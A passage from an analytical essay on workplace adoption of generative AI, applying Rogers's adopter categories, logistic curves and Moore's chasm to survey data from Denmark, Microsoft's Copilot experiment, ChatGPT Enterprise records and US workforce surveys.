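| Encouraged use | 76% | 18% |
| All three | 93% | 28% |

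If a manager counted daily users as early adopters, she would find 7 in 100 workers at one workplace and 28 in 100 at another, although the two employed similar people in the same jobs. The numbers would also differ if she used Rogers's definition and counted the first 16% of adopters. If at most 41% of workers at the first workplace and 93% at the second ever adopted AI, that group would be about 7 and 15 in 100 workers, respectively.

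An earlier analysis of the same survey, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), found that 83% of workers whose employers encouraged chatbots had used one for work, compared with 47% of all other workers. The 47% is higher than the 41% in the table because it includes people who had training or an enterprise chatbot but no encouragement.

Encouragement also changed who used chatbots. Without it, women were about 12 percentage points less likely to have used one than comparable men in the same occupation. The gap was 5 points where employers encouraged use and 3.6 points where they provided training. Encouragement reduced the gap between younger and older workers by about 40%. These gaps narrowed partly because 83% of encouraged workers had tried a chatbot, which left little room for large differences. Humlum and Vestergaard found that encouragement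 on its own may widen the gender gap in frequent use, whereas training narrows the gender gap at every level of use.

Employers did not decide at random whom to encourage, so the differences may have other causes. Users may also notice encouragement more than other workers do, which is also a problem for the link between encouragement and AI use in *Mind the Gap*. To address this, Humlum and Vestergaard used colleagues' reports of the employer's policy instead of each worker's own, and the results held. They also held when the two adjusted for the firm's age, size and productivity and for the worker's tasks. The firm's recorded characteristics explained only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within occupations, so very similar firms had different policies. These checks cannot rule out that some employers began to encourage chatbots because their staff were already keen.

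Telling people that a tool is useful appears to do little to make them use it. In a 2023 survey reported in *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) told some workers how much time experts thought ChatGPT could save them. This changed the workers' beliefs but not their use of it. According to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Who uses ChatGPT?* (2024), employers' restrictions and a need for training often held people back.

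### A randomised release of Copilot

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a Microsoft experiment in which 66 large firms recruited 7,137 workers between September 2023 and October 2024 and gave a random half of them Copilot licences for six months. Nobody had to use the tool. Microsoft's software recorded when workers used it, so the results do not depend on memory.

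Over 90% of licence holders used Copilot at least once, but the average licence holder used it in only 41% of the weeks, and just 1.6% used it every week. The share using it in a given week peaked at 55% when people first got access and settled at about 37% in the last two months. Access was therefore enough to get almost everyone to try the tool, and adoption measured by first use was nearly complete within six months, even though weekly use had fallen.

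On average, licence holders used Copilot in 6.3% of weeks at the firm with the lowest use and 75% at the firm with the highest. A person's employer explained about 26% of the variation in individual use, while earlier habits with email, meetings and documents explained 12% and industry explained less than 5%. All these firms had volunteered to try a new tool early, so ordinary firms might differ even more.

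Dillon and colleagues could not observe what the high-use firms did differently, though they suspected training or management. Their companion paper, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), notes that firms varied in how they trained people and encouraged use. The experiment randomised licences within each firm and left these practices to the firms, so it shows the effect of access but not of encouragement. It also measured an early version of one product, and most of the researchers worked for the company that sells it.

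Licence holders hardly seemed to copy one another. A worker with the typical share of close colleagues who also had licences, about 12%, used Copilot in less than 1% more of the weeks than a worker with none. This is weak evidence against imitation, because 12% usually meant a single colleague. In firms with high use, people were more likely to use Copilot in Teams, Microsoft's program for video meetings, where it can summarise what everyone said. Such a tool may become more useful as more colleagues use it, so giving licences to a whole team at once could achieve more than scattering them across the firm.

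### Company mandates

Tobi Lütke's message to Shopify's staff, which made habitual use of AI a basic expectation, is close to an authority decision. Humlum and Vestergaard cite it as an example of a company changing the terms on which people use AI. They measured only encouragement, so their results do not show what a mandate achieves. There is little evidence on the effects of mandates, and most employers seem far from issuing one. Ipsos' *The uneven transition* (2026) reports that almost half of employees in Denmark say their employer has made AI tools available, but half have no clear expectations for how to use AI.

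Rogers uses seat belts to warn about the risk of forcing people to adopt something. A 1968 law required belts in all new American cars but let drivers choose whether to fasten them. Under the law for 1974 models, cars would not start until everyone in the front seat had buckled up. The public disliked this so much that Congress reversed the rule, and wearing a belt became a personal choice again.

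An employer who orders people to use AI can count log-ins, but a worker can satisfy the count by asking a chatbot one pointless question a day. Use would then rise without adoption in Bohlen and Beal's sense, which requires a person to accept the practice as good and intend to keep it. A mandate could still lead to adoption if people try the tool and find it useful. To tell whether it had, the employer would have to see whether people keep using the tool once it is no longer required.

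Managers may have more influence when they use AI themselves. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) describes a survey of 1,800 workers in which employees whose managers visibly used AI reported 17 points more value from it and 30 points more trust in AI agents. Microsoft sells these tools, and the differences are based on employees' own estimates.

### Which companies bought ChatGPT Enterprise

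*How Organizations Use AI* examines an earlier step, the employer's decision to buy. It uses OpenAI's records up to March 2026 of ChatGPT Enterprise, the paid version that a company manages for its staff. The researchers matched the accounts to financial data on American public companies. Three of the five work for OpenAI, and the other two were its paid contractors.

| Median company in 2024 | Bought ChatGPT Enterprise | No matching account |
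|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2.3 billion | $210 million |
| Employees | 2,934 | 424 |
| Spending on research and development | $113 million | $10 million |
| Market value | $5.0 billion | $316 million |

The buyers also had more revenue per employee. Companies that had already spent heavily on research, software and general administration by 2021 were more likely to buy, which suggests that companies build up the ability to adopt new tools over years. The records do not cover private firms, and a company without an account may still use a rival's product.

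Rogers found that size consistently predicted early adoption by organisations, but he thought it was only a proxy for other things, such as spare money. Evidence on AI partly supports him. Larger Danish firms were no more likely than smaller ones to encourage chatbots, which cost little to try, but they were more likely to buy an enterprise version. Among the buyers in OpenAI's records, larger companies had fewer weekly users and messages per employee. The first companies to buy are therefore not necessarily those where most staff use the tool.

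The amount of text that ChatGPT Enterprise produced grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. It grew about fourfold at companies that already had the product in June 2025, so about half of the total growth came from existing customers and the rest from new ones. Use grew faster in early 2026 at companies that had bought the product at very different times, so the pace did not depend only on how long a company had had it. Something common to all of them, perhaps better models, must have played a part.

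Early-career staff were the heaviest users. Six months after their company bought the tool, they sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user there, while managers and executives sent fewer. But early-career staff made up about 7% of weekly users at the average company, compared with about 24% for managers and directors. The researchers did not know how many people each company employed at each level, so they could not calculate the share of early-career staff who used the tool. Job titles were also missing for some users.

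These results seem to conflict with Gallup's finding that leaders use AI more often than other employees, and with the Northeastern survey, in which workers under 25 were less likely to save time than older ones. Those surveys included people who do not use AI, whereas OpenAI counted messages only from people who do. The number of messages also does not show who gets more from them, since a junior analyst may send many short questions and an executive a few long ones.

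### Counting the firms that use AI

The US Census Bureau estimated that about 18% of firms used AI at the end of 2025. Executives give far higher figures. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, and found that 69% of firms used AI. They note that recent estimates differ by more than a factor of ten.

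Allen thinks survey results differ mainly because the surveys sample different groups and count different things. Suppose an economy has 90 firms with 5 employees each and 10 firms with 500 each. If 10 of the small firms and 8 of the large ones use AI, 18% of firms use it, but those firms employ 74% of all workers. A survey that samples many large firms will produce a figure closer to 74%.

Adoption figures also depend on what counts as use. Executives in the four-country survey counted any use of AI, however slight, and the most common use was writing text with a chatbot. More than two-thirds of them used AI themselves, for an average of an hour and a half a week, and about nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity. Allen adds that executives may feel some pressure to say their firms use AI, and that different people in a firm know different things about it.

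Rogers had already doubted that one person's survey answers can represent an organisation. He cites a survey that asked officials in 276 American cities whether their city had adopted certain budgeting methods. The chief administrator and finance officer of the same city agreed in 86% of cases on one method, but only 60% on another.

Estimates of AI adoption can also differ within one country. *Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of the Danish firms surveyed used generative AI in 2024, while the European Union's survey found that 42% of Danish firms used AI of any kind in 2025. The paper also found that firms with many science and engineering graduates were more likely to use machine learning and similar technologies, while firms with many graduates in other subjects were more likely to use generative AI. A single list of early-adopting firms would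 therefore mix two groups that use different kinds of AI.

Where firms stand on Rogers's scheme depends on the survey used. In the four-country survey, 75% of executives expected their firms to be using AI within three years. If 75% were the ceiling, that survey's adoption rate of 69% would mean that 92% of eventual adopters had already adopted and only laggards were left. The Census Bureau's rate of 18% would mean that 24% had adopted, which would put firms early in the early majority.

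### Workers who go first

Most of the uptake of AI chatbots in the eleven Danish occupations came before employers introduced their own chatbots, training and policies. In Humlum and Vestergaard's 2023 survey, 39.8% of workers in these occupations had already used ChatGPT for work, at a time when many employers restricted it because they worried about confidential data and wrong answers. The share rose to 49.1% over the following year, when most employers introduced these measures. Even in late 2024, 41% of workers whose employers had done nothing had used a chatbot.

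Some workers used AI tools against their employers' rules. Humlum and Vestergaard found that bans were associated with a fall in use to about a third of the baseline rate. Because workers can open a free chatbot in any browser, a ban doesn't prevent use as completely as a department's lack of a word processor once did. Bans would probably work better against agents that need access to the company's own systems. Surveys may miss some unapproved use, since workers have a reason not to mention it.

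About 80% of the usual gender gap remained under a ban, although far fewer people used chatbots. Men must therefore have outnumbered women by a wider margin among the rule-breakers than among other users. A study of Norwegian students, cited by Humlum and Vestergaard, found that men were more likely to say they would keep using ChatGPT if it were banned. Willingness to ignore rules is a kind of disposition, so bans may reveal temperament more clearly than encouragement does. This willingness differs from the careful judgement that Rogers attributed to early adopters.

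Microsoft argues that many workers are ahead of their employers. In early 2026 it surveyed 20,000 people in ten countries and classed 10% of them as skilled users whose organisations were not ready for them. It also classed 16% as "Frontier Professionals", who use agents for multi-step work and help set standards for their teams. The match with Rogers's 16% is a coincidence, because the survey excluded people who never use AI and Microsoft chose the criteria. Among Frontier Professionals, 85% said their manager openly used AI, compared with 64% of other users, so the most advanced users were not clearly acting alone.

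### What an employer can and cannot change

Employers control access, permission and training, which have the most effect on whether people try AI. Encouragement costs little and was associated with the largest difference in AI use of any single measure in Denmark. Workers who received tools and training without encouragement reported smaller benefits, perhaps because some employers introduced them mainly to prevent misuse, as Humlum and Vestergaard suggest.

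A tool will be more useful in some jobs than in others, even if employers encourage everyone to use it. In Denmark, users in marketing whose employers encouraged chatbots estimated that they saved 6.8% of their working hours, while teachers in schools that did not encourage them estimated 0.6%. Workers who start because their employer encourages them may also gain less than those who started on their own, since the workers with the most to gain had a reason to start without being asked. Yet users whose employers encouraged them were 10 to 40% more likely to report benefits such as saving time or doing better work. Encouragement may therefore have helped people use chatbots well, in addition to persuading more people to start. The benefits might still be uneven, since a small share of workers account for most of the time saved in the American surveys.

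Some benefits also depend on changes that no single user can make. In the Copilot experiment, regular users cut the time they spent on email by 31%, or more than three and a half hours a week, but spent as long in meetings as before. A worker can let an assistant summarise her inbox without consulting anyone, but she needs her colleagues' agreement to shorten or cancel a meeting. An employer can reorganise such work, but this takes longer than buying licences and belongs to the later stages of Rogers's process. In late 2024, even among Danish employers who combined encouragement, an enterprise chatbot and training, 72% of workers in these occupations did not use a chatbot every day.

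## What the adopter curve predicts about the spread of AI at work

Forecasters can't yet use Rogers's curve to work out how much further AI will spread at work, because nobody knows how many workers will eventually use it. The usual method is to count the workers who have adopted a tool, identify which group is adopting now, and calculate how much growth is left. The second step requires the eventual total, because each group is a fixed share of it.

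In May 2026, 45% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs. The next person to start belongs to a different group under each of these ceilings:

| Ceiling | Share of eventual users who have already started | Group of the next person to start |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of workers | 90% | Laggards |
| 90% of workers | 50% | Late majority |
| 100% of workers | 45% | Early majority |

The next person has the same job and temperament in every row. Only the assumption about other people's future choices changes.

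The next survey changed the groupings again. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which publishes results from the Real-Time Population Survey, gives 40.5% for August 2026, almost five points lower than in May. At that level, the next person to start is in the late majority if the ceiling is 50%, and in the early majority if it is 90%. With the 50% ceiling, the May figure would have made the next person to start a laggard.

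### Two curves through the same data

The dates a forecaster gets from the logistic formula that Griliches used for hybrid corn depend heavily on the ceiling she chooses. She converts each quarterly figure P into ln(P/(K − P)), where K is the ceiling. If adoption is following a logistic curve, the converted figures lie on a straight line whose slope is the speed of adoption. The May figure of 45.2% becomes 2.24 with a ceiling of 50% and 0.01 with a ceiling of 90%, so adoption is nearly complete in the first case and about halfway to its ceiling in the second.

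The table gives the results of fitting both curves to the eight quarterly figures from August 2024 to May 2026.

| | Ceiling of 50% | Ceiling of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the curve and the survey | 1.6 points | 1.2 points |
| Forecast for August 2026 | 45% | 47% |
| Forecast for August 2027 | 48% | 55% |
| First laggards adopt (84% of the ceiling) | December 2025 | November 2030 |
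| Adoption reaches 95% of the ceiling | April 2027 | April 2034 |

Both curves fit the data about equally well. The difference in fit is smaller than the survey's sampling error, so the data are not enough to tell which is right. Their forecasts for the next quarter are less than two points apart, but their forecasts of when the process will end are seven years apart.

Extended back to November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, the two curves would put generative AI use at 10% and 19% of workers. Actual use rose from almost nothing to a third of workers in 21 months, hardly moved for the next half-year and then climbed again, which no single S-curve does.

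Both forecasts were also too high the first time they were tested. The survey figure for August 2026 was 40.5%, 5 points below one forecast and 6 below the other. Refitting the curves with that one figure added moves the date for reaching 95% of the ceiling from April 2027 to late 2027 on the first curve, and from April 2034 to mid-2036 on the second.

### Where a ceiling could come from

Dekimpe and colleagues faced the same problem with mobile phones and used outside information to set the ceiling. Several figures could serve as the ceiling for AI. One is a 2023 estimate, cited in Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of American workers. Another is the 56% that computer use at work had reached by 2003, when its growth had slowed. With either ceiling, the next new user in May 2026 would have been in the late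 majority, but the 80% ceiling would have left much more growth to come.

Occupations with high adoption give some information about the ceiling too. Bick and colleagues report that 71.9% of managers used generative AI for work in the second quarter of 2026, up from 49.6% a year earlier. A ceiling of 50% is therefore impossible for managers, though it could still hold for the workforce as a whole. Suppose 40% of workers have jobs like managers' and 90% of those workers end up using AI. The overall ceiling is then 54% if 30% of everyone else uses it, and 72% if 60% do. The ceiling depends heavily on the people who use AI least now, and managers' rapid adoption is little evidence of how many of them will eventually use it.

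Forecasts of who will use AI are more reliable than forecasts of when they will, because exposure scores rank occupations reasonably well. However, Bick and colleagues report that 49% of laundry and dry-cleaning workers and 76% of people who repair computers and office machines use AI, about twice the shares that common scores predict. These workers do manual jobs, but they also look things up, plan and write to customers.

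### Comparison with computers and the internet

Another way to forecast is to assume that AI will spread as an older technology did. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) compares the adoption of generative AI with that of personal computers and the internet at similar times after launch.

| Technology | Launch date they used | Years since launch | Used it at work | Used it at all |
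|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | August 1981 | 3 | 25% | 20% |
| Internet | April 1995 | 2 | No figure | 20% |
| Generative AI | November 2022 | 2 | 27% | 40% |

The shares at work are percentages of workers, and the shares in the last column are percentages of the population. AI was about level with the computer at work but far ahead of it outside work, where 34% of people used AI and 5% used computers. The government's internet figures do not separate work from other uses, so they don't allow the same comparison for the internet at work. For use of any kind, the St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) estimated that the internet took about five years to reach the level AI reached in two, and computers took about twelve.

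The 2024 paper described AI and computers as spreading equally fast at work. The journal version, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, published in 2026, describes AI as spreading faster. The economists had revised their estimates for the same period, raising the August 2024 figure from 28.1% of workers to 33.3%. The tracker now shows a larger lead for AI, with about 44% of workers using it, a share that computers took three times as long to reach.

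These comparisons depend on the start date chosen for each technology. Bick and colleagues chose 1981 for the PC because IBM released its PC that year, and it was the first computer to sell over a million units. But three popular computers, including the Apple II, had gone on sale in 1977. Counting from then would make 1984 the seventh year instead of the third, and AI's spread would look even faster by comparison. Bick and colleagues based their start dates partly on ChatGPT's answers to questions about each technology's first mass-market product.

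Choosing an earlier starting date for AI has the opposite effect. OpenAI began offering GPT-3, an earlier model, to software developers in 2020. Counting from then, AI took about six years to reach its mid-2026 level, which is more than half the time computers took. ChatGPT is the more natural starting point because few workers outside software could have used GPT-3, but few office workers could have made much use of an Apple II in 1977 either.

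Cost is a more serious objection. In 1984 an employer had to buy an expensive machine for each desk, and home internet users later had to buy a modem and a subscription, but AI runs on devices people already own. David Deming made this point himself in the Harvard Gazette's *Generative AI embraced faster than internet, PCs*, describing computers and the internet as base layers on which AI could spread. Bick and colleagues concluded that equal adoption does not imply equal benefit. An employer who paid thousands of dollars for a computer must have expected a large benefit, whereas a worker will try a free chatbot for a small one.

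AI's low cost also makes the comparison with computers less reliable as a forecast. If AI use at work kept spreading three times as fast as computer use did, it would reach 56% of workers, the computer's 2003 level, in early 2030. But cheap access speeds up early adoption much more than late adoption, because the people who have not yet started are not waiting for the price to fall. The recent pace is also uncertain. AI use at work rose by 10 percentage points in the year to May 2026, about four times the computer's yearly gain in the late 1980s, but by 3 points in the year to August 2026, about the same as the computer's gain.

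The comparison with computers is more useful for showing who adopts a technology first. Workers with degrees were about twice as likely as others to use AI in 2024, and the same was true of computers in 1984. Younger workers were ahead in both cases. Men, however, led women by 7.5 percentage points with AI, whereas women had led with computers because so many of them did clerical work.

### Students at one American college

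Few surveys record when each person started using AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Generative AI in Higher Education*, asked students at Middlebury College, a selective college in Vermont with about 2,800 undergraduates. They emailed everyone between December 2024 and February 2025, and analysed answers from 634 students, weighted to match the college's mix of subjects. Students counted as users if they had used AI for their studies that semester, and 82.7% had. The semesters in which current users said they had started give this curve:

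| When they started | Share of all students | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Before spring 2023 | 9% | 9% |
| Spring 2023 | 11% | 21% |
| Autumn 2023 | 16% | 37% |
| Spring 2024 | 20% | 57% |
| Autumn 2024 | 26% | 83% |

Students have adopted AI much faster than workers, about a third of whom used it for their jobs in late 2024. Students write, summarise and solve problems all week, and AI does these tasks well. The student figure also includes occasional users, since 24% of students had used AI only a few times in the semester and 11% used it daily or almost daily.

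The college's adoption curve also has the wrong shape for Rogers's scheme. On a normal curve, the number of new adopters peaks when half of the eventual adopters have adopted. By spring 2024 more than half of the college's students had already adopted AI, so adoption should have been slowing even if every student was eventually going to use it. Instead, more students started using AI in the following semester than in any earlier one.

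Rogers's method gives odd groups when applied to these dates. The mean adoption date falls midway between autumn 2023 and spring 2024, and the standard deviation is about 1.4 semesters. His cutoffs produce no innovators, 25% early adopters, 20% early majority, 24% late majority and 31% laggards, even though these laggards had started using AI within two years of ChatGPT's launch. If the remaining 17% of students all started in the next semester, these laggards would move into the late majority.

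Part of this is due to imprecise dates, a problem Beal and Rogers also had because they knew only the year in which each farmer adopted. Students also had to remember when they began. Another 6% had used AI for their studies in an earlier semester but not in the current one, and Contractor and Reyes counted them as non-adopters, which lowers the earlier figures. Even if those students had been spread evenly across the four earlier periods, autumn 2024 would still have had the most new users.

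The college is a poor model for a workplace in one respect, since each student can decide alone whether to use AI. But policy mattered there too. When Contractor and Reyes asked students how likely they would be to use AI under different rules, the likelihood was 39 percentage points lower under a ban than with no restrictions. Use also varied by subject, from 54% among literature students to 87% in the natural sciences, even though they were all on one campus and the same tools became available to them on the same day.

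### Moore's chasm

The best-known addition to Rogers's curve is the gap that the consultant Geoffrey Moore placed between early adopters and the early majority. *Crossing the Chasm* (1991) argues that many high-technology products sell well to the first group and then stall before they reach the second. Moore described early adopters as visionaries who want a big advantage over competitors and will put up with faults to get it, and the early majority as pragmatists who want a finished product, support and references from people like themselves. Visionaries are poor references for pragmatists, so their enthusiasm does not carry over. Moore advised companies to win one small market completely and then use its customers to persuade the neighbouring one.

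If Moore is right, a forecaster cannot assume that adoption will keep rising past 16%. Rogers disagreed, writing that past research gave "no support for this claim of a chasm between certain adopter categories".

Goldenberg, Libai and Muller (2002), in *Riding the Saddle*, looked for dips in the sales of a large number of consumer electronics products. For between a third and a half of them, sales rose to an early peak, fell too far and for too long to be a random fluctuation, and later passed the first peak. They attributed this "saddle" to two markets that adopt at different speeds and communicate little with each other, which is close to Moore's idea of the chasm. Their definition requires sales to recover, so the study cannot show how many products fall into the chasm and never recover.

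Chandrasekaran and Tellis (2011), in *Getting a Grip on the Saddle*, tested whether the chasm explains saddles, the temporary drops in sales that can follow a product's take-off. Saddles were common in their sales data for ten products in 19 countries. On average they started nine years after take-off, when 30% of the market owned the product, and lasted eight years, with sales 29% lower at the worst point. For information and entertainment products, the evidence supported both a chasm and newer technology as causes. For kitchen and laundry appliances, it favoured recessions and newer technology over a chasm.

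The 30% figure fits poorly with Moore's account. A product's eventual adopters cannot outnumber the whole market, so a product that 30% of the market owns has reached at least 30% of them. The average dip therefore began well after the boundary where Moore put the chasm. Dips do happen, and some seem to come from differences between groups of buyers, but Rogers's 16% line does not predict when they begin.

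### Whether AI at work has stalled

Nielsen (2025), in *AI Is Crossing the Chasm*, argued that AI is many products, some of which had already crossed the chasm while others were stuck. He put the United States, China, large firms, software development and marketing among those that had crossed, and Europe, small firms, logistics and AI agents among those that had not. He predicted that most of the rest would cross in 2026 or 2027. He thought those still stuck lacked what Moore called a whole product, because customers had to clean their data and connect AI to old systems themselves.

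Nielsen's division by type of use is sensible, but he applies it loosely. He lists the technology industry and finance on both sides. He also calls Denmark a laggard because only 28% of its firms used AI, although that is past the 16% line that defines the chasm. He shows only that some uses are growing more slowly than others, which would also be true if there were no chasm.

The Real-Time Population Survey cannot show whether AI stalled at 16% of American workers, since a third of them already used it at the first full survey in August 2024. If there was a pause at that point, it was over in less than two years. There have been several later scares:

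| Period | What happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| August to November 2024 | Use at work fell from 33% to 31% of American workers | It passed its old level by May 2025 |
| June to August 2025 | AI use fell at large American firms | Use across all firms was still much higher than a year before |
| August to November 2025 | Gallup's share of workers using AI hardly changed | It rose by four points in the next quarter |
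| May to August 2026 | Use at work fell from 45% to 41% of American workers | Not yet known |

According to Allen, the share of all firms using AI grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, even though it fell among large firms over the summer. Wilkins reported in *Enterprise, Disengage* that the share of firms with more than 250 employees using AI dropped from nearly 14% in mid-June to under 12% in August, the largest fall since the Census Bureau's survey began in 2023, and took this as a sign of a major slowdown.

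The drop in August 2026 is harder to dismiss because it is more than twice the usual chance variation between two waves. The share of working hours spent with AI also fell, from the 6.3% that Nordqvist reported for May to 5.3%, so the remaining users did not increase their use enough to make up for those who stopped. Use of any kind, at work or elsewhere, fell only from 62% to 61%, so the change was mostly at work.

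This also differs from a saddle. Chandrasekaran and Tellis studied sales, and when sales fall by 29%, the number of owners still grows, only more slowly. A fall in the number of users means either that people have stopped using AI or that the survey reached different people. The second explanation fits other surveys better. Gallup's figures for total and daily use both rose over the same three months, and the summer survey by Lazer and colleagues put monthly use at 45%. Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* that the share of American adults who use AI at least six days a week, for any purpose, rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August.

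In November 2026, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* compared three American surveys of AI use at work. The one by Hartley and colleagues showed a decrease, while the other two showed increases. One of those two was the Real-Time Population Survey, and the comparison included its figures only up to May. Its August figure fell, so two of the three surveys have now recorded a decrease. Its next wave should show whether the August drop was a fault in the sample. For now, frequent use is rising steadily while the number of users is flat or falling, which looks more like the pause Gallup recorded in late 2025 than like pragmatists refusing a product that visionaries loved.

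### The dispute over the pace

The disagreement about curves comes from a larger one about what limits the speed of adoption. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between progress in AI methods, the building of useful products, and adoption. Methods can improve very fast, but Narayanan and Kapoor think adoption moves at the speed at which people and organisations change their habits, rules and structures. Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, but gained a lot when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor also objected to the comparison with computers because it counts users and ignores how many hours they use the tool.

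Rinehart (2026), in *The AI revolution is running ahead of the workplace*, reports that AI raises output on single tasks. In one call centre, it let workers resolve 14% more problems an hour. But most firms are still running pilots, and managers blame scattered data, old computer systems and the difficulty of measuring results. A study of employees at Slovakia's central bank estimated that moving people to the tasks where AI helps them most could raise total output by more than 7%, but only if the employer reorganises the work.

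Rinehart compares AI to the tractor, which spread through the American Wheat Belt in the late 1910s and took two more decades to reach the Corn Belt. The example partly undercuts his argument because, by his own account, early tractors did a narrow range of jobs, and Corn Belt farmers waited until manufacturers produced affordable models, such as the Farmall, that could do many. Those farmers may also have been slow to reorganise, but his account includes no evidence of it.

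Cost can slow adoption even when a tool works. Brookings describes a model of computer vision, AI that interprets images, in which 80% of the visual tasks studied could technically be automated, but automation would save firms money on only 23% of them, measured by wages. In a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year, checking ingredients takes about 6% of their time, so a camera system could save at most about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to build. If suppliers sold one system to a whole industry, up to 88% of the work would be worth automating.

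Chatbots are already closer to that second case. One company trains the model and millions of people use it without adapting it, so the bakery's problem does not explain why an office worker has not tried one. The problem does apply when a firm wants AI connected to its own records and procedures, which is where Rinehart finds firms stuck.

The opposing view is that firms are slow to adopt AI because the tools are not yet good enough. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in a December 2025 essay that people use slow diffusion to excuse what AI still can't do. Companies hire new staff constantly, he wrote, although hiring is slow and risky. An AI system that could learn a job as a person does would be easier to take on, because it could read all of a company's documents in minutes and, once trained, be copied. He concluded that firms are not rushing to hire such systems because none exist yet.

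ChatGPT Enterprise use sped up in early 2026 among new and old customers alike, which fits the view that better tools drive adoption. The rapid uptake of Codex among OpenAI's own lawyers and recruiters fits it too. But better tools cannot fully explain adoption, because the confidential records and fixed procedures that seem to hold medical secretaries back would remain even if the model were perfect.

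A third position is that AI spreads differently from earlier office technology because workers can start using it without their employers. In 2024, 27% of American workers used AI for their jobs, while the Census Bureau found only about 5% of firms using it. Bick and colleagues quote Aaron Levie, the founder of the storage company Box, who saw employees in the early 2010s open accounts on their own and later bring the product into their companies. The best recent evidence that this route can be fast is that use among managers rose 22 points in a year, a faster rate than computers at work ever reached in the American surveys.

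According to the Stanford lab's summary of a survey of executives in seven countries between May and July 2026, only 4% of firms, on balance, expected to go from using no AI to using some within three years. Executives in most of the countries expected the use of generative AI to decrease. They may be wrong, since many had not foreseen how quickly their own staff would take it up, but their forecasts do not suggest that many more firms are about to start using AI.

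Some of this dispute comes from measuring different things. Those who think AI is spreading quickly count the people who use it. Narayanan, Kapoor and Rinehart are more interested in how much work it changes, and by that measure 5% of working hours after almost four years is a slow start. The adopter curve covers only the number of users, so a forecaster could predict that correctly and still be badly wrong about the effect on work.

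Hours of use would be a better test of the rival explanations. If the AI tools' missing abilities hold firms back, hours should jump at many firms within months of a better model's release. If the need to reorganise holds them back, hours should rise at different times, as each firm changes the way it works. The ChatGPT Enterprise records for early 2026 look more like the first pattern, but they cover only companies that had already decided to buy.
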